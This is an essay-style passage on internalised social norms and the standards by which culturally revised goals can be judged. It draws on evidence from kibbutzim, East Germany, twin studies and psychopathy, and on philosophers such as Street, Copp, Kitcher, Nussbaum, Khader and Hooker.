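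Gintis also argued with Parsons. In 1972 he proposed that economists stop taking people's wants as given, because economic institutions help form them. Parsons published a comment, and Gintis replied in 1975. In 2003 Gintis cited that reply and Wrong's essay for the view that people sometimes treat obedience as a strategic choice.

Gintis gave an example of a norm that socialisation can't sustain. Many people have thought that everyone should contribute according to ability and take according to need, but he wrote that no society has lasted long with incentives based on this principle, whatever its moral merits. He suggested that people who ignore it fare so much better that others copy them.

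### Equal shares on the kibbutz

The Israeli kibbutzim are a good test of how far socialisation can change what people want, because few communities have had so much control over how children grow up. Settlers founded the first of these communal villages, Degania, in 1910, and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. Members owned no private property and shared their pooled income equally. The founders hoped to create a "new human being" who cared more about the group than about himself. Children slept in communal houses away from their parents, and collective schooling taught them socialist and Zionist values.

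Virtually all kibbutzim still shared equally in the mid-1980s, when Degania was about 75 years old, and for many years their members lived better than the average Israeli. Members had financial reasons to stay as well as their values. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2007) treats a kibbutz as a kind of insurance. Young people join before they know how much they will be able to earn, and those who turn out to earn a lot support those who don't. This gives the high earners a reason to leave, but leaving means losing their share of the common property.

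Suppose half the members could earn 100 elsewhere and the other half 60. Equal sharing gives everyone 80, plus the use of common property worth K. If a high earner also values living by the principle of equality at v, staying is the better choice when

80 + K + v ≥ 100, or K + v ≥ 20.

If K is 25, even a member who cares nothing about equality will stay. If K falls to 5, only members with a v of at least 15 will stay. A sudden loss of wealth therefore tests how much equality matters to members.

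Such a loss came in 1985, when the government's programme against inflation left many kibbutzim with huge debts. How much each owed depended largely on luck and the timing of its loans. New regulations also ended the system of kibbutzim guaranteeing one another's debts. More than a fifth of members left between 1983 and 1995. The better educated and more skilled were more likely to go, and fewer people left the richer kibbutzim. By 2004 only about 15% of kibbutzim still shared everything equally, while most let members keep part of what they earned. Abramitzky estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in wealth raised a kibbutz's chance of keeping equal shares from about 14% to 26%.

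Ideology had some influence too. Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main movements were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal shares. But wealth explained more of the differences between kibbutzim, and ideology did not predict how many people left. Abramitzky measured ideology by a kibbutz's movement and its members' votes for socialist parties. These are poor guides to how guilty members would feel about leaving, so he may have underestimated the effect of values. The 16 religious kibbutzim, which he excluded, mostly kept equal shares, but they had also escaped the financial crisis.

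According to Stanford Magazine, people born on a kibbutz had less ideological zeal than the founders, even though they had grown up in a system designed to instil its values. This makes it harder to attribute the founders' devotion to upbringing, since they had chosen the life as young adults. Some later recruits may have joined for the money, since *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* found that people who entered kibbutzim had been earning less than those who did not.

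Gintis's claim is too strong as he states it. The kibbutzim kept equal shares for longer than many governments last, and the Hutterites, a Protestant group now living mainly in North America, have held property in common for most of the years since 1528. Both consist of small communities in which leavers forfeit their share and everyone can see who is shirking. One Degania veteran recalled that nobody said a word to one man who had shirked, but the atmosphere in the dining hall that evening was such that he left the next morning. Equal sharing has therefore relied on outside pressure as well as conscience, and that pressure is hard to reproduce in a country of millions.

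### Bringing the children home

Kibbutz members gave up equal sharing when it became expensive to keep, but economic pressure can't explain why they gave up the communal children's houses, because that change was itself expensive. During the 1970s and 1980s, parents increasingly brought their children home to sleep, and kibbutzim borrowed heavily to enlarge the parents' apartments. Some of the debts that later threatened equal sharing came from these loans.

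The anthropologist Melford Spiro studied one kibbutz in 1951. When he returned in 1975, he found that women who had grown up in the children's houses wanted more time with their own children than the founders' ideals allowed. In *Gender and Culture* (1979), he concluded that motives that do not come from culture had re-emerged. However, kibbutzim had never changed men's work as much as women's. Women still ran most of the nurseries, kitchens and laundries, so girls could have learned a conventional idea of motherhood by watching adults. They also knew that other Israeli children slept at home. Spiro's explanation fits Gintis's view that some norms are too demanding, but a kibbutz in which men did half the childcare would have been a better test.

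### East Germans and the state

From 1949 to 1990, East Germans lived in a communist state that controlled schools and the press, while West Germans lived in a market economy. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a large survey to test whether this difference had affected people's views. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar West Germans to say that the state should do so entirely or mostly.

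Self-interest explains some of this gap, since the East was poorer and received large subsidies. Allowing for the subsidies removed about a quarter of it. The remaining gap was much larger among people who had lived longer under communism. Among those born after 1975, East Germans were 3 to 11 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favour state support, depending on the question. Among those born by 1930, the gap was 21 to 49 points. State support was one of the regime's central values, yet even East Germans who had joined the protests against the regime in 1989 and 1990 favoured it more than West Germans did on four of the five questions in 1997.

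East and West Germans already differed before the country was divided. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that left-wing parties won 40.6% of the vote in the future East in December 1924, compared with 25.4% in the future West. About a fifth of East Germans also moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control were probably more likely to go. Becker and colleagues advise caution in attributing the whole gap to communism. Their evidence makes communism's effect uncertain, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap is so much smaller among younger people.

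The gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points between 1997 and 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that at that rate it would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification. About two thirds of the change came from people changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones.

When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, convergence had slowed greatly. East Germans were still 9.8 points more likely to want the state to support the sick, and that gap had shrunk by only 1.5 points in 15 years. At that rate it would take another 98 years to close. The gaps over support for old people and for those who need care would take 144 and 208 years, though the gap over support for the unemployed was on course to close by about 2025. Long projections from such small changes are very unreliable, but the earlier estimate was clearly too optimistic. Much of the narrowing since 1997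 also came from West Germans growing to favour state support more.

Some of the difference has passed to people who never lived under communism. Among roughly 870 Germans born in the 1990s, those with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and the old, though the result for the old was only marginally significant. Being born in the East or the West made no clear difference. The Local's *Gender equality and religious tolerance* (2025) describes a survey in which East and West Germans born after reunification held more similar values than older generations did, but DW's *Where does Germany stand 35 years after reunification?* (2025) describes a wide gap even among the young.

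These survey answers are weaker evidence of internalised norms than what happened on the kibbutz, because people can tell an interviewer that the state should look after the sick without giving anything up. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln cite experiments in which East Germans showed less solidarity than West Germans towards anonymous partners. Under communism, many people seem to have learned to expect help from the state without becoming more generous to strangers.

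### How much do parents matter?

Children often share their parents' values, but they may have inherited a similar temperament rather than learned from them. Twin studies try to separate the two. Identical twins have the same genes, whereas fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers divide the variation in a trait into a part due to genes (A), a part due to the environment that children in a family share (C), and everything else, including measurement error (E). In the simplest model, the correlations between twins are

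identical: r₁ = A + C  
fraternal: r₂ = A/2 + C,

so C = 2r₂ − r₁. If identical twins correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins at 0.25, then C is 0.05 and A is 0.40. The family environment would account for 5% of the variation, genes for 40% and everything else for 55%.

*Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* describes the influence of the shared environment on most adult traits as usually modest. In 1990 Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported that identical twins raised apart were about as similar in personality as those raised together, with average correlations of 0.50 and 0.49. Values are partly heritable too. In *The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of young adult twins, genes accounted for 53% of the variation in concern about the environment. Genes may affect such values indirectly. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues,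 2016) cites twin studies in which some of the same genetic differences influenced both values and personality.

Adoption studies show that parents have more influence on some political values. Emily Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the attitudes measured, parents had influenced their children through both genes and the home. The home had the most influence on egalitarianism and on whether people placed themselves on the left or the right. This makes it more plausible that East German parents passed on their views about the state. But adoption agencies choose stable homes, so we can learn little from these studies about children whose parents neglect them.

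If C, the share of variation that twin studies attribute to the shared family environment, is small, then parents can change little by raising their children differently from their neighbours. Upbringing could still have a large effect, because an influence that everyone shares produces no variation. If every family in a village teaches that stealing is wrong, the family environment will explain none of the differences in honesty, even if all the children would steal without the teaching.

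The effect of a shared culture appears only in comparisons between cultures. Suppose two countries of equal size differ by one standard deviation in how much their people value thrift, and families have no influence within either country. The variance within each country is 1, and the difference between their averages adds 0.25. A study of both countries together would attribute 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the variation to the environment that people share, while a study of either one would find none. *Worldwide Well-Being* reports that the shared environment accounted for 16% to 23% of the variation in happiness worldwide, but for virtually none in earlier studies within countries.

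This is a problem for any account in which good norms spread mainly because some parents teach them and others don't. It is less of a problem for Gintis's account, which also relies on teachers, elders and rituals that reach every child in a community.

### People who internalise little

Psychopathy is a combination of traits that includes callousness, a lack of guilt and often impulsive or antisocial behaviour. In 2011 Gintis, using the closely related term "sociopaths", put their share at 3–4% of men and cited estimates that they make up between 33% and 80% of chronic offenders in the United States. In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and colleagues combined studies of 11,497 adults in the general population and estimated that 4.5% were psychopaths. The figure was 1.2% in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, the standard clinical measure, which relies on trained assessors. Psychopathic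 traits vary by degree, so any percentage depends heavily on the cutoff researchers choose.

Psychopaths' main difficulty doesn't seem to be ignorance of the rules. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prison inmates to pick out acts that would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others. This fits Gintis's distinction between knowing how to follow a norm and wanting to.

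Upbringing may still make a difference. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied 561 children adopted early in life. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous, despite little or no contact with them. The link was weaker when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. The study was observational, so the encouragement may not have caused the difference, and not all callous toddlers become psychopaths. But the result suggests that some children who are hard to socialise can still be socialised.

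### What makes a norm easy to absorb?

Gintis suggests that people more readily internalise an unselfish norm if it resembles something that already benefits them. Telling the truth is usually in our interest, so we can easily come to think we should tell it even when it isn't. Being known for punishing people who harm us is also in our interest, and this may lead us to believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment.

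Some norms require people to give up much more than others. If one buyer in ten would never discover the cracked axle, a cart seller who is always honest gives up 20 coins on one sale in ten, or 2 coins a sale on average. The high earner on the kibbutz gives up 20 out of every 100 they could earn elsewhere, every year. Common property can make up for this loss, but a norm of honesty needs much less support.

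The size of the sacrifice can't be the only thing that matters. Tibetan monks give up having children, and the South Fore risked jail to eat their dead. In both cases the whole community honoured the practice, and people had religious reasons to think it worth the sacrifice. The children's houses had the community's support too, but they separated parents from their children every night, so the desire they opposed had little chance to fade. A norm that people can satisfy by voting or answering a survey can last for decades after the state that taught it has gone, because nothing in daily life makes it hard to hold.

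Gintis also concedes that whole societies sometimes change their values too quickly for socialisation to explain. Some of these changes may involve norms that few people had internalised, such as the Saudi norm against wives working outside the home.

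## By what standard should a culturally revised goal be judged?

A norm corrects a desire only if the desire was faulty by some standard. The main candidates are fitness, the needs of the group, the person's welfare, and what the person would endorse on reflection. Gintis uses fitness, but other standards lead to different conclusions. For example, smaller families have lowered fitness while probably improving many people's lives, and female genital cutting injures girls but is associated with more surviving children in some West African groups.

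### Fitness

Few philosophers treat fitness as a guide to how to live. The biologist Edward O. Wilson came close in *On Human Nature* (1978), which proposed that ethics should begin by valuing the survival of humanity's common pool of genes. Wilson thought it made more sense to care about the pool than about one's own line of descent, because sexual reproduction soon breaks up anybody's combination of genes.

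In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Stanovich borrows Richard Dawkins's distinction between replicators, such as genes, which pass on copies of their structure, and vehicles, the organisms that carry them. Human bodies and minds exist because building them once led to more copies of the genes involved. But having children is a poor way to perpetuate oneself, because a descendant five generations on carries about one thirty-second of a person's genes. Stanovich thinks people who understand this should set their own goals instead of serving their genes' replication. Prospect's review of the book gives contraception as an example.

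Samuelson and Swinkels's account of intermediate goals explains how vehicles can have goals of their own. A review on Susan Blackmore's website compares the genes of complex animals to engineers who give a Mars robot general goals because it is too far away to steer.

Genes do not literally have interests, but Stanovich's argument does not depend on their having any. That a desire once increased the number of copies of some gene explains why people have it, but gives them no reason to act on it. For example, learning that his love for his adopted daughter does not help spread his genes gives a man no reason to love her less.

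Stanovich applies the same reasoning to culture. "Memes", ideas that pass from mind to mind, are also replicators, and they can spread whether or not they benefit the people who hold them. Times Higher Education's *Break the shackles of genes and memes and escape to utopia* gives the example of an ideal of martyrdom, which can spread even if it kills people before they have children, whereas a gene for sterility would die out. Replacing an inherited goal with a learned one is therefore not necessarily an improvement.

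Fitness might still be evidence of what is valuable. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, much as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. If so, the goals that helped our ancestors reproduce would tend to be goals worth having.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against this. People almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, to help their families and to return favours. Selection can explain these judgements by what they led our ancestors to do, just as it explains why a hand pulls back from a hot surface. Adding that the judgements were also true complicates and obscures the explanation without explaining anything more. Street thinks that if we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would probably judge killing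 children quite differently.

She argues against realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks or would think on reflection. If selection had nothing to do with such truths, relying on it to find them would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If realists instead say that selection led us towards these truths, they offer a scientific explanation that is worse than its rival.

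David Enoch replied in 2010 that our evolved attitudes could match the truths about value even if our ancestors never detected any of those truths. If survival is at least somewhat good, selection for attitudes that promote survival will push people towards correct ones. This is a reasonable defence of realism for someone who already accepts that survival is good, but it gives little support to fitness as a standard, because survival could be good even if leaving nine descendants is no better than leaving three.

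### The needs of the group

Aurelia is on a crowded bus beside an old man whose wallet is almost falling out of his pocket. She knows that stealing it would be wrong and that nobody would catch her, and she asks why the wrongness should matter. In *The Wrong Answer to an Improper Question?*, Copp (2010) bases his answer on the purpose of morality. People have to live together to get most of what they value, but limited resources and limited sympathy bring them into conflict. A shared moral code eases this "problem of sociality". On Copp's society-centred theory, theft is wrong if the code that would best meet the society's needs forbids it. Those needs include physical safety, cooperation, internal harmony and peace with neighbouring societies.

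By this standard, norms that everyone has internalised can still be wrong. In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, Copp imagines a society whose members firmly believe that birth control is wrong, although a code that permitted it would better serve the society's needs. According to the theory, they are mistaken. Copp originally held that the best code has authority because the society would be rational to choose it. He later decided that serving the society's needs was enough to give it authority.

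The theory may also approve of norms that seem plainly wrong. In a review of Copp's *Morality in a Natural World*, Gampel asks why a society couldn't thrive by teaching its members that outsiders deserve no moral consideration, and suspects that most societies have done so. Copp can reply that societies need peace with their neighbours, but that need only gives them a reason to consider neighbours strong enough to cause trouble.

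Aurelia could also accept the theory and still take the wallet. Copp grants that the theory doesn't show this would be irrational. It shows that stealing would be a particular kind of failure, a breach of the rules that let people live together. He adds that rationality faces the same challenge, because someone who thinks reason sometimes demands immoral acts can ask why she should be rational. This is a fair answer to people who assume that self-interest needs no justification. But the villager on night watch still has a moral reason that, as far as the theory shows, she could rationally ignore.

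Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, describes how the group standard arose. Chimpanzees care about one another enough to live in groups, but not enough to do so smoothly, and at tense times they can spend up to six hours a day on grooming and reassurance. Kitcher thinks our ancestors were in a similar position until they began to agree on rules, probably about sharing food and avoiding violence. The rules were a remedy for "altruism failures", in which one group member disregards what another plainly wants.

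Kitcher calls ethics a social technology and judges changes in it as we judge changes in transport. A faster and safer vehicle is progress even if no perfect vehicle exists. In his view, ethical truths, where there are any, correspond to rules that would survive all further progress. Like transport, ethics has acquired new functions, such as helping people to develop their talents, and these can conflict with the original one. He thinks people can settle such conflicts only through discussion, in which philosophers have no special authority.

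Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, finds two versions of morality's original function in Kitcher's account: preventing the trouble that altruism failures cause, and preventing the failures themselves. In a small band that needed every adult's cooperation, preventing the trouble meant preventing the failures, because anyone whose wishes the others ignored could make trouble. A ruler with enough soldiers can prevent the trouble while the failures continue, by frightening people into keeping quiet. Kitcher says that this treats only the symptoms. Buchanan replies that if the function was to prevent trouble, the ruler has fulfilled it, and that if it was to respect everyone's wishes for their own sake, Kitcher has built a moral commitment into an account that was supposed to explain where morality came from.

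Smith argues in *Function and Truth in Ethics* that if the function of ethics is to sustain cooperation, women are men's equals only to the extent that treating them otherwise would disrupt cooperation. On this view, women who had internalised their own subordination would be entitled to less because they would disrupt cooperation less. Smith quotes Amia Srinivasan's objection that Kitcher explains what caused people to accept women's rights, whereas the equality of men and women justifies those rights.

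Kitcher accepts that a norm can succeed without being good. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012), he acknowledges that ethical training can "warp" people and that hierarchy changed the ethical project in ways that made altruism failures harder to remedy. He also distinguishes following the rules one has learned from adopting better ones. He reminds anyone who rejects ethics altogether of the tense life it allowed our ancestors to escape, and asks what the alternative would be. This reply works better against a whole society than against one person, because someone like David Hume's "sensible knave", who breaks the rules only when it is safe, is happy for everyone else to keep them.

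### Welfare, and learning to want less

People don't usually need persuading to care how well their own lives go, so a welfare standard avoids the knave's question, at least when the norm affects only the person who holds it. L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) defends a subjective version, on which people's lives go well when they are satisfied with them, provided that their satisfaction is informed and autonomous. A priest or planner then can't overrule someone's judgement of their own life by appealing to an ideal that person doesn't share.

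However, satisfaction is an unreliable measure, because an internalised norm can change what satisfies people. Suppose a girl wants schooling, paid work, a say in whom she marries, children and the respect of her village, but gets only the last two, so two fifths of her wants are satisfied. If her elders teach her that decent girls don't want the first three, and she stops wanting them, the figure rises to 100%, though she has gained nothing. If a teacher later revives her wish for schooling by persuading her that she could have gone to school, the figure falls again.

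The philosopher Jon Elster analysed such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. A Stoic or a Buddhist deliberately tries to want less, but the fox's desire changes without his noticing, to relieve the frustration of wanting what he can't have. Elster suggested that people with adaptive preferences tend to think less of what they can't have, while people who change their desires deliberately tend to think more of what they have. He argued against utilitarians that if a society's restrictions have shaped what people want, the restrictions can't be defended by pointing out that people have what they want.

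Many people who internalise a restrictive norm never had the desire it rules out, unlike the fox, who at first wanted the grapes. Martha Nussbaum observed this in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in Andhra Pradesh, in India, who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water but did not think of their conditions as unhealthy until they learned otherwise through a government programme. She also pointed out that some adaptation is harmless, as when children give up wanting to fly like birds.

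How a preference arose can't settle whether it is bad. Nussbaum relies instead on a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and control over one's environment. Everyone is entitled to the opportunity to exercise each capability, but may choose not to. A woman who fasts for religious reasons could eat, while a starving woman could not, so only the starving woman lacks a capability. By this standard, people can be wronged even if they are content with their situation. But someone has to choose what goes on the list, and people who reject an item may feel that outsiders are imposing their own norms. Nussbaum answers that the list came out of discussion across cultures and remains open to revision.

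Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), was more worried about treating poor women as dupes. A woman who eats last and least may believe that her husband and sons deserve more. Or she may think the arrangement is unfair but judge that she would lose the family's protection if she challenged it. Only the first woman has internalised the norm, and lecturing the second on self-respect would be useless and insulting. Khader counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change given better conditions and a chance to examine it. An aid worker who suspects such a preference has reason to talk with the woman but can't yet be sure what is wrong.

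Khader's definition is the most useful of the three for judging internalised norms, because it allows for women who comply strategically and doesn't take contentment at face value. But it needs an idea of flourishing that is independent of the preference being judged, and it depends partly on what the woman would think of that preference after examining it.

### Endorsement on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. An addict may want heroin and wish that he didn't. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* explains that Stanovich builds on this distinction and on Robert Nozick's idea of bringing one's desires into "rational integration". By this standard, a learned goal passes if the person, having thought about it, wants to be moved by it. The girl who visits her grandmother only to avoid guilt might fail,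 while a girl who is glad to be the kind of person who visits would pass.

People judge a norm by values that have the same origins as the norm, so the test may not give them the final say it seems to give them over their genes and upbringing. Street makes this point about evolved values. Reflection always means "assessing some evaluative judgements in terms of others", so if selection contaminated all our values, it contaminated the ones we would use to correct the rest. Culture can do the same. If a woman's elders taught her that wives should obey and that it is arrogant to question one's elders, the second value will count against rejecting the first whenever she reflects on it.

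A person can't judge all her values at once from outside them, but she can use some of them to examine others. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes the sensation enjoyable. The sensation no longer gives him a reason to let the leg heal, but he has plenty of others, since he needs to walk to do most of what he cares about. Similarly, a woman who doesn't mind going hungry may still have a reason to eat if she wants to be strong enough to look after her children.

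Other people can also supply values or doubts that she lacks. Kitcher's example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to write a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He wrote it but felt "afflicted" in his mind. Most people around him did not feel this way, and he could not tell by introspection whose reaction was right. He became confident that slavery was wrong only after long discussion with other Quakers and with people who defended it. As Kitcher says, even that discussion was badly flawed because it excluded enslaved people.

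Street argues that our inability to step outside our values is a serious problem only for realists, who think truths about value are independent of us. If they are right, using unreliable judgements to correct other unreliable judgements won't bring us closer to those truths. Street instead holds that what is valuable for a person is simply whatever would survive scrutiny by the rest of that person's values, so nobody needs to step outside them. Gibbard showed an unwelcome consequence of this view by imagining a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants above all to torture people and who would not change his mind however much he reflected. Street later accepted that such a person would have reason to torture, and many philosophers take this as proof that her theory is wrong.

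A wife whose values all support her submission raises the same difficulty less dramatically, because she will endorse her submission if she only reflects on it. Khader's test goes further because it depends on what she would think in better conditions, with food, safety and some experience of other ways to live. This makes her less likely to approve of an oppressive upbringing just because it shaped her values, but whoever applies the test has to decide which conditions are better, using values she may not share.

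### Counting the cost of teaching

A goal may be admirable by any of these standards and still be very hard to instil. Brad Hooker takes this difficulty into account in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), where he defends rule consequentialism. On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks the moral code whose internalisation by the overwhelming majority of each new generation would have the greatest expected value. He measures value by welfare, with some extra weight for the worst off.

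Hooker sets the overwhelming majority at 90%, because no code will ever gain universal acceptance and a good code needs rules for dealing with people who ignore it. For him, internalising the code includes resenting others who break it. He counts the time and effort of teaching a code, and the psychological burden on those who learn it, against that code. He doesn't count the trouble of converting adults who already hold a different code, because that would give an entrenched prejudice an advantage for being entrenched.

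Suppose 100 children are growing up in a village where some households go hungry each year, and they could be taught either of two codes. Under the simpler code, people must give a tenth of their harvest to the hungry. Under the harder one, they must work out what every household needs and give whatever would do the most good. The harder code directs food more accurately, so each person who holds it does more good, but children take years to master it and many adults constantly worry that they have given too little.

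| | Give a tenth | Give whatever does the most good |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from each person who holds the code | 10 | 12 |
| Benefit when 90 people hold it | 900 | 1,080 |
| Cost of teaching and upholding it | 200 | 450 |
| Net benefit | 700 | 630 |

The harder code would score 180 higher if we ignored the burden of internalisation, but it scores 70 lower when we include it. It would score higher again if better teaching brought that burden below 380, so the best code can change with a society's schools. The same reasoning favours rules with few exceptions and rules that ask for moderate sacrifices.

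The result also depends on how we measure welfare. Under a third code, the hungry might learn that it is shameful to want more food. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, this code could score higher than both others, since it would be easy to teach and would leave few wants unsatisfied. Hooker's method therefore needs a measure of welfare that a code can't raise just by changing what people want, such as whether they have enough to eat.

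Critics have long asked why anyone who cares about good results should keep to a rule when breaking it would do more good. In 1956 J. J. C. Smart called keeping to the rule in such cases "rule worship". A villager who can see that her neighbours need a fifth of her harvest seems to have a better reason to give a fifth than to give a tenth. Hooker's code would include a rule to prevent disasters, so she would have to give more if her neighbours were starving. In less extreme cases the code might leave the extra gift to her generosity.

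Hooker's deeper answer is that he accepts his theory because it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do and gives those convictions a single explanation. The theory doesn't rest on a commitment to maximising good results. He therefore justifies judging codes by welfare through reflection that starts from our convictions, most of which existing codes have taught us.

A code that would work best if 90% of people held it may also work badly when hardly anyone does. Copp acknowledges a similar problem with his own ideal code, which could be counterproductive to follow in a society that follows a different one. If the best code for a region required every village to give up its weapons, the first village to disarm might not survive the next raid.
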